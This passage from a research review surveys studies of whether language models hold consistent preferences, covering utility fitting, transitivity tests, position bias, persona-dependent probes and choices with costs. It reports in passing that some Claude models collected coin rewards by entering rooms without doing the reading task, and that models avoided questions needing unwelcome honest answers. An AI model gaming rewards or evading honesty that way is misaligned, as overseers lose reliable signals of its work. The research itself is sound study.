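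The experiment also included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The researchers compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models. This result is substantive because the utilities were fitted to how often models chose one option over another, which did not force lotteries to match their averages. The same trend appeared when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

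### Position bias, indifference and gaps

Mazeika and colleagues use "scale" mostly to mean capability, which they measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The correlation between a model's MMLU score and how well a utility function predicted its choices was 0.76.

Part of this trend may come from position bias, which was rarer in larger models. When averaging over the two orders leaves a pair evenly split, no utility function can predict the model's choice better than chance. A model that answered "A" in both orders for 30% of pairs and followed a perfect ranking for the rest would score only about 85%, even though its answers on the remaining pairs were fully consistent.

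Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use position to express indifference when a question forces them to choose. GPT-4o, for instance, always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option was listed first. It chose the money when the researchers raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made utility functions fit better across many models.

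These results fit a preferential gap and indifference equally well. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed to raise the amount slightly, say to $3,100, instead of jumping to $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an indifferent agent satisfies completeness too.

The fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages, different wordings and labels, and prompts with typing errors. They also changed little when the question followed a long software-engineering task. But across 500 very different outcomes, a correlation can stay high even when outcomes of similar value switch ranks.

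Such changes matter for the study's best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate exchange rates, the researchers fitted the utility of N lives in each country with a curve of the form a ln N + b. If a is 0.5, a shift of 0.35 in utility doubles or halves the exchange rate. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently depending on the context in which they were deployed. An exchange rate measured in one context may therefore not hold in another.

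### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. If it prefers A+ to A but chooses B over A+, its preferences form a cycle.

The researchers started with outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write three worse and three better versions of each. Each resulting seven-step ladder varies one property, such as the depth of a recession. People reviewed the ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 of 146 that passed an audit in which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had to recognize the intended order.

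The models under test then did two tasks. In one, they chose between steps of the same ladder. In the other, they compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each step, and there are 3,000 curves in total. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next.

The experiment covered 16 settings, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. Models chose the better step of a ladder 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves never fell. That share ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, a model without chat training, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

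| Model | Reasoning | Better step chosen | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | Off | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
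| Opus 4.6 | On | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models, by 33 percentage points for Nano (the smallest), 20 for Mini and 17 for the full-size model. But it lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The pass rate did not rise steadily with model size. Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. Two small models without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%) and Ministral 3B (58.2%), did about as well as the full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

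### What the pass rate measures

A flat curve passes because it never falls. This is often appropriate, since a consistent model may prefer a cure for a deadly disease to all seven versions of a pay rise. But a model that ignores the outcomes and always answers "A" also produces a flat curve, with a win rate of 50% at every step. Its choices between steps of a ladder can be used to detect this, since it would pick the better step only half the time.

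Flat curves matter most for Opus 4.6, which has the highest pass rate. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves passed but only 58.0% showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Opus ordered the steps correctly 98% of the time, so it understood the differences between them. Its flat curves may be reasonable, but they are weak evidence of whether its preferences change consistently as an outcome improves.

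Flatter curves may also explain part of the benefit of reasoning. In all three GPT-5.4 models, the share of curves with a significant trend fell when reasoning was on, by about 9 percentage points for Nano, 12 for Mini and 11 for the full-size model. If all the curves that lost their trend went from failing to passing, they would account for more than half of the improvement in the two larger models, but less than a third in Nano. A better comparison would report the pass rate separately for curves with a significant trend.

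A small dip, by contrast, makes a curve fail even if the rest of it rises. Suppose a model's true rate of choosing one step over the alternative is 50%, and its true rate for the next, better step is 55%. In 20 independent trials of each, there is a 31.7% chance that the model chooses the better step fewer times than the worse one. A curve has six places where this can happen. If the true rates rose evenly from 35% to 65%, the curve would pass less than a tenth of the time, even though the model's underlying preferences were perfectly ordered.

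But this calculation does not describe the actual experiment, because the researchers ran every trial at temperature 0. Ten repetitions of a question in the same order should then give the same answer, apart from small irregularities in the computation. The 20 trials therefore contain little more information than two, and random sampling cannot explain most of the dips.

However, temperature 0 can make a tiny change look large. If the probability of choosing the ladder outcome falls from 51% to 49% between neighbouring steps, in both orders, the recorded win rate drops from 100% to 0%. The model's most probable answer has changed, but the model was nearly indifferent at both steps. Exact answer probabilities would show how large each dip was.

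The way the researchers scored GLM-4.5 Base may explain its very low pass rate. They used the probabilities it assigned to the answers instead of collecting written answers. If these probabilities went into the curves directly, neighbouring steps would almost never tie, and the slightest dip would count as a failure, whereas the other models could pass with long runs of identical win rates. The base model's curves were close to orderly, since a curve that only rises or only falls accounted for an average of 96.4% of the variation in its win rates, one of the best results in the study.

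The researchers also checked the ladders by using a step's position to predict held-out choices. Position helped significantly for about 95% of ladders, so the models were responding to the improvements. The researchers acknowledge that the models may still have been unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

The pass rate also varied by subject. Among models without reasoning, it averaged 68% for ladders about life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But there were only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so the differences may be due to the particular ladders rather than their subjects.

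### One ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain models' inconsistencies, using the comparison with simulated data described earlier. Seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters compared 50 items in each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

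In nearly every combination of model and task, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than the simulations predicted. The violations remained when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

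The violations varied widely in size. In the separate analyses, OLMo 3 7B's choice probabilities in the moral dilemmas fell short of the standard by an average of about 9 percentage points more than noise would predict across sets of three. For Qwen 3.6 35B's comparisons of cities, the excess was 0.02 percentage points. With this many answers, a test can detect departures from a single ranking that are too small to matter to a user.

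These results rule out a single ranking with independent noise of the same size for every option, but not the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which allows each outcome its own amount of noise. Suppose the average utilities of A, B and C are 1.1, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The model then gives A over B 51% of the time, B over C 92% and A over C only 64%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 92% for the last pair, even though each outcome has a single average utility. A clear cycle in the majority choices, like GPT-OSS 20B's, would contradict this model too.

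Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model switches between several transitive rankings. They fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings, each with its own noise, and compared its predictions for unseen pairs with those of a single ranking. The version with several rankings did as well or better in most cases. On the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The DeepSeek estimate is close to the maximum of five, and the method was less reliable with five rankings in tests on artificial data.

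The same analysis of human answers to the dilemmas found three rankings. The most common, with 59% of the weight, broadly matched Gemma 4 31B's ranking and protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. But the human data combine the answers of many people, who may each have had only one ranking, while a language model's answers all come from one system.

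Switching between several rankings cannot explain every violation of strong stochastic transitivity. Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas violated it, yet the analysis found only one ranking. The noise in the model's choices may be correlated across similar people, but Chawla and colleagues could not distinguish this from switching between rankings.

The factual tasks show that inconsistency need not involve values. Denver was the third-largest of the 50 cities in two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, but it was 41st in the most common ranking. Patchy knowledge explains this more naturally than competing preferences do. A model's judgments of outcomes also depend on facts, so contradictory judgments about a carbon tax could come from unstable beliefs about its effects. A tester could check for this by asking about those effects separately.

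### Ranking moral violations

Wasson and colleagues tested whether models rank moral violations. Their vignettes illustrate seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike. The researchers made six sets of seven vignettes, from more to less severe. For every pair within a set, five models chose which act was morally worse, without reasoning first. Each pair was presented in both orders. The researchers treated each order separately, which gave 60 groups of 21 choice probabilities.

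The choices fitted a single ranking, by the standard of weak stochastic transitivity, in 36 of the 60 groups (60%), far above the 0.24% expected from random answers. But the choices were often weak, and only eight groups had a ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability for every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a ranking in 10 of its 12 groups and meeting the 90% standard in six.

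Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast treated harm to physical well-being as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other. The acts were the same in both orders, so the difference is hard to defend as sensitivity to morally relevant details.

Position bias could also have helped models pass if one order always listed the principles in the same sequence. Reversing every pair would then reverse the apparent ranking, and a strong bias of this kind would produce an almost complete reversal like Grok's.

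When the researchers averaged across each model's 12 groups, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking. The four rankings were similar, with physical harm first and disloyalty last. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from their separate groups. Even the shared pattern may not reflect moral principles, because people had rated the physical-harm vignettes as more serious than the disloyalty vignettes in every set.

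### Where the results agree and conflict

Mazeika and colleagues report cycles in fewer than 1% of random sets of three for the largest models, while about 40% of curves failed the ladder test. The gap between these figures is smaller than it looks. Each curve contains 21 sets of three made up of the alternative and two steps. If a model prefers the fourth, sixth and seventh steps to the alternative, but not the fifth, the curve fails even though only one of the 21 sets forms a cycle. If every failing curve had one such cycle, about 2% of the sets across all curves would be cyclic. The ladder test also includes many more close outcomes than random sets do.

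Both studies are therefore compatible with models that rank very different outcomes reliably but make mistakes when comparing similar ones. Their conclusions differ mainly because Ajayi and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a single reversal disqualifies a curve. That standard suits predicting individual choices in close cases, but a utility function that correctly predicts 92% of choices can still summarize a model's broad preferences well.

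A more serious conflict concerns averaging over the two orders. Mazeika and colleagues did this throughout, treating the averages as a model's preferences and the effect of order as indifference. Wasson and colleagues treat the effect of order as evidence that the ranking itself is unstable. Indifference is a plausible explanation when only close pairs change with order, as happened most often in the portfolio experiment. It explains Grok's reversal only if the model was close to indifferent among nearly all seven acts, which would mean it barely ranked them.

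The two most recent studies also disagree about whether models switch between several rankings. Chawla and colleagues' choice model implies probabilities that a mixture of transitive orders can reproduce exactly, but Wasson and colleagues found such probabilities in only 13 of their 60 groups. Part of the disagreement may come from Wasson and colleagues' test, which makes no allowance for small deviations. For example, probabilities of 0.999 for A over B, 0.999 for B over C and 0.99 for A over C fail the test, although these choices follow a single ranking almost perfectly. Chawla and colleagues showed that several rankings usually predict choices at least as well as one, but several rankings may still not describe the choices fully. The studies also tested different models, so neither result refutes the other.

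### Whether coherence grows with scale

The larger GPT-5.4 models were better at recognizing an improvement but not always better at keeping their comparisons with other outcomes in order. Without reasoning, accuracy in choosing between steps of a ladder was 95.8% for Nano, 98.4% for Mini and 99.0% for the full-size model, and the models ranked the same way with reasoning. But Mini had the highest share of curves that never fell, both with and without reasoning.

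Recent models also differ little in how well a utility function predicts their choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Averaged over these four subjects, accuracy on unseen pairs ranged from 93.4% to 95.6%. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B reached 93.6%, slightly more than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

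This result is compatible with the original trend, which related coherence to exam scores in models mostly from 2024 or earlier. Small models have improved greatly since then, so a recent one may be more capable than an older model many times its size. Coherence of this kind may rise until a model can reliably understand and compare the outcomes, and then level off.

Training differences also make it hard to isolate the effect of size. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this could make the small models more coherent than the larger ones. Testing this would require training models of several sizes on the same data, with and without a larger model's outputs.

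## Choices between tasks and choices with costs

When a language model chooses a kayak over a carbon tax, as in the experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, its choice doesn't bring about either outcome. Its answers may form a consistent ranking without affecting anything else it does. Training may also have taught it how to answer such questions (for instance, that lives matter more than property) without making it work harder when lives are at stake. Several recent studies therefore compare models' stated preferences with their behavior, or attach consequences to their choices.

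### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, seven models ranked a set of outcomes and then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two entries without seeing the promise.

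The entries written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work when asked, because entries written after a plea for effort beat entries written without one 76.8% of the time. The promises did have some effect when they were bad enough, since entries written when winning would fund something harmful beat entries written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

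This is a real gap between ranking and effort, but the test was hard to pass. In three of the four subjects, every outcome was a number of lives saved, so even a low-ranked outcome was worth working for. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. However, they did no better work for high-ranked outcomes than when no outcome was promised, which is harder to explain this way.

A model's preferences may predict its advice better than its effort. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five models at the UK AI Security Institute. According to the summary in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

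### Principles, dilemmas and games

Other researchers compare the general principles a model states with its choices in particular situations. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) calls the principles stated preferences and the choices revealed preferences. But the situations are still hypothetical, so a model that chooses to redirect a trolley has only answered a more detailed question.

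This agreement also depends on which answers the researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its stated ranking and the ranking implied by its choices was about 0.2. When the researchers let it answer "equal" or "depends" in the questions about values, and dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas too reduced the correlation to near zero or below for many models, because few firm choices remained.

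The middle result suggests that a model's firm priorities carry over to particular cases, while forced answers where it has no firm priority add noise. Much of a complete ranking can also come from the test itself, since models declined to rank two values in at least 48% of comparisons when they were allowed to.

A mismatch has more possible causes in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used 15 standard tests from economics and psychology to measure how much weight language models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The language models then played three games in which private gain conflicts with a shared good. The preferences measured by the tests did not consistently predict how the language models played, but a model of behaviour fitted to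 one game helped predict choices in the others.

A player that gives little to a common fund may be selfish, may expect its partner to give nothing, or may not plan beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences together with tendencies such as short-sighted planning and repeating the previous move. Their results suggest that, to predict an agent's behaviour in one kind of interaction, a tester should measure its preferences in a similar one.

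### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models choices that determined what they did next. Each model named one of two tasks on the first line of its answer and then had to start on it. There were three experiments:

- **Length:** the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40.
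- **Questions:** the model chose which of two questions to answer. Most came from the website Quora, and some were invented to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write anything.
- **Work:** the model chose between two tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations.

In the work experiment, the researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens to save money. The models had no information about this limit when they chose, so the choice appeared to involve doing the whole task.

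The models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, like sorting words, than for creative ones, like inventing metaphors. Almost all preferred the invented questions to every category of real ones. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. A deployed assistant rarely chooses its questions, so it is unclear how these preferences would affect its ordinary work.

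Wang and colleagues measured consistency by counting how often a model's choices among three Quora questions or three work tasks formed a cycle. They also measured the strength of its preferences, meaning how far its estimated chance of choosing one option over another was from 50%. They compared both measures with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests. More capable models had fewer cycles among the Quora questions (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences among both the questions (0.51) and the work tasks (0.55).

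These two trends may partly be the same trend. The models answered at temperature 1, with one comparison for each pair, so a model with weak preferences would often produce cycles by chance. Suppose a model has one fixed score for each of three questions, and chooses A over B and B over C 60% of the time each. If its choices follow the usual formula for such scores, it chooses A over C 69% of the time, and its answers form a cycle 22% of the time. A second model that makes each of the first two choices 90% of the time produces cycles only 2% of the time. The second model is more decisive, but both have a single, ordered set of scores.

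### What position bias does to the trend

Position bias also creates cycles here, because Wang and colleagues put each pair in a random order. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest bias, with odds of 257 to 1 that it would pick the first of two equally attractive work tasks.

The researchers repeated the analysis without the models that had a strong position bias, which they defined as picking one position at least about 76% of the time when the options were otherwise equal.

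| Choices | Models included | Correlation between capability and cycle rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | All 20 | −0.67 | Below 0.01 |
| Quora questions | 14 without strong position bias | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| GDPval work tasks | 13 without strong position bias | −0.25 | 0.42 |

With all the models included, the correlation for the work tasks ranged from −0.41 to −0.63 when six other measures, including other test scores and release dates, replaced the Intelligence Index. Much of the apparent gain in consistency on work tasks may therefore come from position bias in weaker models. The result for Quora questions is more robust, although it too loses significance (−0.43, with a p-value of 0.13) when the analysis uses only the models' rank order.

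The filtered result does not rule out the trend on work tasks. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with true values from about −0.70 to 0.35. Five of the seven excluded models were also among the eight least capable, and narrowing the range of capability tends to weaken a correlation.

Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered figures more representative. They argue that a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whether the cycles come from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function. This is right if the question is whether someone could exploit the model, because a trader who controls the order of the offers can use either weakness. The argument is less convincing as a way to show that the model has conflicting preferences about work, because a model that picks whatever comes first may have no preferences about the tasks at all.

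### Points, threats and free time

When an agent has to give something up to get an option, its choice can show how strong its preference is, as well as which option it prefers. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had models pick a number from 1 to 3 and earn that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earned the model free time.

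The researchers tested eight models on six kinds of consequence. They found no detectable trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations. Only five showed what they considered meaningful coherence, such as a model giving up points once a penalty passed a certain severity.

A model can fail this test without violating an axiom. The prompt set the models the goal of maximizing points, so a model that picked 3 regardless of the penalty would be following instructions consistently. The penalties were also only described, and no model actually lost computing power, so a model that recognized this had no reason to give up a point.

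### Letters and coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let models act on their preferences over a longer period. They first asked each of three Claude models hundreds of times what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to mention AI and creativity.

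Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters from users. One room's letters were about the model's favourite topics. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model. After a tour of the rooms, the model could move around, read letters or wait, and it automatically answered every letter it read.

In a third of the 90 sessions, the model explored freely. In another third, entering a room cost coins once the model had read four letters. The model received 200 coins to spend. The favourite room cost 20 coins, the criticism room cost 2, and each of the others cost 10. In the remaining sessions, the model instead earned coins for entering rooms, with 2 for the favourite room and 20 for the criticism room.

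| Model | Favourite letters, free exploration | Favourite letters, entry costs | Favourite letters, entry rewards | Most-read room with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% | Favourite topics |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% | Criticism |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% | Criticism |

When they explored freely, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 favoured the letters they had said they preferred. Sonnet 3.7 read its preferred letters only about as often as the 25% expected by chance. When another room paid ten times as much, only Opus 4 still read its favourite letters most often, averaging 3.6 of them against 3.3 from the criticism room.

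Tagliabue and Dung think Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 showed a strong preference by continuing to visit the most expensive room. But they acknowledge that they never gave the models a reason to save or spend coins, or told them how many counted as a lot. Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins in every session with a recorded balance, so it never had to give up one room to afford another. One payment also gave access to all 20 letters in a room, although Sonnet 4 often didn't understand this.

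The researchers also acknowledge that linking coins to rooms let a model collect rewards by walking in and out without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 did this for most of its sessions and earned an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Opus 4 sometimes did it too, but in one session it refused to visit more rooms and spent its time in the hallway writing about its own hypocrisy. Tagliabue and Dung argue that the letters must have influenced the models, because otherwise all three would have maximized coins the same way. However, the models also differed in how well they understood the rules.

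The percentages probably understate the effect of the incentives, because they include the four letters each model read before any costs or rewards began. In the sessions with rewards, these letters made up more than a third of the total.

An agent's choices can also be consistent with each other without matching what it says it prefers. Sonnet 3.7 acted much like an agent that wants coins, a consistent preference, though it had never mentioned coins when asked about its interests. A model's statements about itself can also be unstable. In a separate experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a 42-item questionnaire about well-being, scored from 42 to 294. Sonnet 3.7's average score rose from 210 to 253 when each item followed an unrelated dialogue that the model also had to rate.

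### Evidence from actual use

Nearly all the evidence on the consistency of language models comes from choices that researchers set up. No published study appears to have tested a deployed agent's purchases, recommendations or delegated decisions for consistency over time. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) propose a field of research on agents that shop for people. They offer no new data and list the consistency of the agents' choices as an open question.

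The closest evidence comes from shopping tests. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that AI agents tested by Visa failed nearly half the time on purchases such as televisions and laptops. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma with eight models in a simulated shop. The models chose the lowest unit price less often when their instructions were vague and looking at product details had a cost.

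Neither result measures inconsistency. An agent can fail to buy a television because it cannot use the website, and an agent that skips a costly inspection may save more than it loses.

Records of use are scarce partly because agents still complete few purchases on their own. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) reports that agents finish only a fraction of realistic online transactions and that few people use the checkout services built for agents. Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen (2026) report in *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* that most consumers also check an assistant's recommendations before buying. A sales record would therefore often show the customer's decision instead of the agent's.

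Good records would add real money, prices that change for ordinary reasons, and choices by agents that have no cue that they are in an experiment. An agent that bought groceries for one household every week would produce the kind of data needed to test GARP. The records would also show how often close choices and conflicting offers occur in practice, which we cannot learn from laboratory results. If such cases are rare, an inconsistency that looks serious in an experiment may cost users very little.

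Such data would be hard to interpret if it contained only what a receipt shows. A household's needs change from week to week, and the agent's choices reflect its user's preferences as well as its own tendencies. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) found that an agent's shopping behaviour reveals how much its user is willing to pay, even when the user's description mentions no amounts. Developers also replace the underlying model, and Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that such updates can substantially change which products agents buy.

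A useful log would include the user's instructions, every option the agent saw and their order, the model version, and whether a person approved the choice. A company could then rerun past decisions with the options rearranged to find out how many purchases depended on the original order.

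## What an observed inconsistency shows

If a language model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, it is not following one fixed ranking without error. At least eight other explanations remain, and a tester can distinguish most of them with further questions because they predict different patterns of answers.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random error around one ranking | Reversals mostly involve options of similar value and differ from run to run. | Repeat each question and compare the violations with simulated noise around one ranking. |
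| Response to position or wording | The answer changes when only the presentation changes. | Swap the options or reword the question, and analyse each version separately. |
| Reinterpretation of the menu | The choices are consistent for a menu other than the one on offer. | Offer each option alone, and state any information the menu might imply. |
| Several rankings or personas taking turns | Answers agree while one ranking is active and conflict when the tester pools them. | Assign a persona, or ask linked questions in one conversation. |
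| Preferential gap hidden by forced choice | An improvement that the model clearly recognizes does not settle its choice against a third option. | Improve one option slightly, and allow "I can't compare them" as an answer. |
| Heuristic for a problem that is too hard | Violations become more common as the problem grows. | Present the same options in a smaller problem, or allow more reasoning. |
| Conflict in the training data | Violations cluster around subjects or items on which the texts disagree. | Train copies with and without the conflicting texts. |
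| No preferences at all | Even large improvements don't change the choice, and one choice doesn't help to predict another. | Make one option much better, and try to predict choices left out of the analysis. |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Conflicting texts may be the reason a model has several rankings, and a model with a preferential gap may default to whichever option comes first. A tester therefore needs to know how much inconsistency remains after controlling for each explanation. The order of the options is a sensible place to start, because swapping them only doubles the number of questions, while training new copies of a model is expensive.

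The portfolio experiment shows how to tell position bias from a lack of preferences. Position decided none of the choices when one portfolio was better in both respects. After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster found that the gap between the two options' token scores averaged 6.1 in those comparisons, but only 1.8 when the portfolios were about equally good. The models did have preferences, and position decided choices where those preferences were weak.

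### A cycle from three transitive rankings

A language model could behave like the professor whose nearest meeting place depended on that day's classroom. Suppose it follows each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time.

| Active ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Most frequent answer | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

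Every ranking is transitive, but the most frequent answers form a cycle. The same happens in an election with three voters who hold these rankings, where each option loses to another by two votes to one. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalized it as the voting paradox.

How often a tester sees a cycle depends on how they run the test. If each question starts a new conversation and the model draws a new ranking each time, a set of three answers forms a cycle a third of the time (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other). If one ranking stays active for all three questions, the answers never form a cycle. At temperature zero, the answers always form a cycle.

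Frequencies for separate pairs cannot show that rankings exist, because a model with no rankings that made each choice independently, with the same two-thirds probabilities, would produce identical frequencies. The tester has to look at several answers from one conversation. Even then, a model may avoid cycles only because its earlier answers are in the context and it generates later ones to be consistent with them.

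The second answer helps separate these possibilities. If the model first picks A over B, the active ranking must be ABC or CAB, so it should pick B over C half the time. If it first picks B over A, the ranking must be BCA, and it should pick B over C every time. A model that only avoids contradicting itself would not be expected to show this difference, because either answer about B and C is consistent with either answer about A and B.

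The inequality for mixtures of rankings also rules out some cycles. If a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time, neither a mixture of transitive rankings nor random error around one ranking can explain its choices.

Chawla and colleagues call their view of language models a "parliament of thoughts". Millions of people with incompatible values wrote the text that models learn from, and many annotators then judged the models' answers by different standards. A model could plausibly acquire several preference rankings this way, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the rankings they inferred correspond to anything inside the models.

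### Looking for preferences inside the model

Some evidence about personas, the characters a model can adopt, comes from inside the network. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, and estimated each task's utility from these choices. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts a task's utility from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network as it processes the task. On unseen tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

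The researchers also instructed Gemma to play an evil persona. This persona's utilities correlated slightly negatively with those of the default assistant (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's utilities to some extent (0.24). The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones under the default persona, and this order reversed under the evil persona. A comparison probe that used only a representation of the text did not show this reversal.

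The probe's weights also define a direction in the network's internal space. The researchers could move Gemma's chance of choosing one of two tasks from about 1% to 99% by pushing its processing of that task along this direction and its processing of the other task the opposite way. Pushing with the same strength along a random direction had no effect.

These results make it hard to maintain that Gemma's choices between tasks express no preferences in any sense. They also suggest that the active persona affects those preferences, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas. However, the experiments examined how a model represents preferences. They did not test whether its preference cycles disappear when a tester fixes the persona, which would show more directly whether personas explain inconsistency.

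### Menus as given and menus as interpreted

An agent with one stable ranking can also look inconsistent because it misunderstands what it is choosing from. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization. The agent has a broader idea of economics than the user and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

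In this model, the agent turns each menu S into an interpreted menu I(S) and picks the option in I(S) that comes highest in a fixed ranking. The only condition on the interpretation is monotonicity, which means that if every option in S is also in T, then every option in I(S) is also in I(T). Adding an option to a menu therefore never makes the agent overlook another that it would otherwise have considered.

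The following example adapts one from Kops and Tsakas, with drinks in place of letters. Suppose an agent ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, but takes "tea" to mean coffee, "coffee" to mean water, and "water" to mean tea.

| Menu as given | Menu as interpreted | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | Coffee, water | Coffee |
| Coffee, water | Water, tea | Tea |
| Tea, water | Coffee, tea | Tea |
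| Tea, coffee, water | Coffee, water, tea | Tea |

The agent violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives if we use the menus as given, because it picks coffee over tea but switches to tea when water becomes available. It also picks tea from a menu that doesn't include tea. If we use the menus as interpreted, it picks its favourite available drink every time.

Kops and Tsakas prove that when the agent has only swapped the labels, as here, its choices reveal both the labels and the ranking. Single-option menus are enough to find the labels, because this agent takes coffee when offered only tea.

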